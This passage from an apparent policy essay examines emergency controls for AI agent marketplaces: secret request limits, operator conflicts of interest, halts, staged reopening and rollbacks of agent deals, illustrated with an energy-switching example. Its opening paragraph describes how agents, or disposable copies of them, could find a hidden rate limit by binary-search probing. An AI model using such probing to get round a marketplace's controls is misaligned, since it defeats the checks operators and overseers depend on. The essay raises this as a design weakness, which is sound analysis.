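However, agents may be able to discover a secret limit. Suppose a marketplace blocks any agent that sends more than a certain number of requests an hour, somewhere between 100 and 1,000. An agent can send 550 and learn from whether it is blocked which half of the range contains the limit. Each test halves the range, so seven tests would locate the limit to within about seven requests. An owner with many copies of an agent could run the tests without risking the copy that does the real work. A limit on the whole market would be much harder to find this way, because each test would take thousands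 of agents and might stop trading for everyone.

Secrecy also makes the operator hard to check. Suppose the energy marketplace earns £20 for each switch. The first wave brings it £240,000 and the second £320,000, so it has a strong reason to let the agents keep switching. If C owned the marketplace, it would have a reason to halt switching as soon as A cut its price. In either case the operator could claim that a secret formula had produced the decision. The silver exchanges' governors and Hyperliquid's validators faced suspicion because they had money at stake, and a secret rule would have made that suspicion harder to answer.

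As a compromise, the operator could publish the type of trigger and the response, but draw the exact threshold at random each day from a published range. It could give the threshold to an outside auditor before trading begins and publish it that evening. Traders would know roughly what to expect, and anyone could later check whether the operator had followed its rule. Tomašev and colleagues would also give certified human overseers the power to intervene, and want independent bodies to provide the AI systems that judge agents' work. Such oversight would help only if the operator could not dismiss an overseer whose decisions cost it money.

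### Starting again and undoing deals

The proposals are thinnest on what happens after a halt.

| Proposal | How activity resumes | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| *Virtual Agent Economies* | After automated or human review | A clear dispute process, without details |
| *Distributional AGI Safety* | After someone classifies the problem and, if necessary, contains it | None described for a halt |
| Denton | No procedure, though the controls should be reversible | None described |
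| Breeden | Left open | Left open |
| Reid and colleagues | No procedure for ending a market halt | Arbitrators for disputed deals |

Keeping the market closed until someone has classified the problem is sensible if the danger is severe, but a problem that nobody understands could keep it closed indefinitely. An operator of an agent marketplace could fix the length of a halt in advance, as American exchanges do, and require a named person to give reasons for extending it.

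Reopening everything at once could also repeat the surge. If the energy marketplace lifts its pause at noon while A still advertises £123, all 12,000 agents may sign at 12.01. The marketplace should first ask A how many homes it can supply, cancel duplicate requests, and then admit the agents gradually. Tomašev and colleagues mention procedures for safely resuming activity after an unwarranted interruption, and note that stopping an agent properly means tracking any tasks it has passed to other agents. Otherwise, those agents may keep signing contracts after the first one has stopped.

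Most of the proposals barely cover deals that agents have already made, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends rollbacks. These are standard ways to void or undo agents' actions, much as banks void fraudulent payments. Rollbacks could protect users from an agent's mistakes and limit the damage if a hijacked agent spreads harmful instructions to others.

Chan and colleagues also warn that people may watch their agents less carefully if they can always undo the results, and that checking the requests could take a lot of work. They therefore suggest that users might pay an insurance premium or part of the cost. Some actions are also impossible to undo, such as physical harm by an agent that controls a robot.

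Few designs include emergency controls. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even these mechanisms are meant to undo an agent's own actions and their effects, which is a different task from an operator cancelling deals between two parties.

A rollback suits the energy market poorly because no agent made a mistake. The operator could cancel the 12,000 switches at 10.05, before A had bought more electricity. The homes would lose combined savings of £24,000 a month, and the other suppliers would get their customers back. By noon, A might have bought electricity for all 12,000 homes, and cancelling then would leave it with no one to sell that electricity to. The operator could avoid most of this by holding the switches before deciding whether to cancel them.

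Reid and colleagues go further than most on reversing transactions. They suggest a clearance period and, for valuable deals, a cancellation window with agreed arbitrators and standards of evidence.

In the energy market, a free right to cancel could make matters worse. An agent could sign with A at 10.00, cancel at 10.05 because B looked cheaper, and cancel again a few minutes later. The marketplace could prevent this by letting only the household cancel, not its agent.
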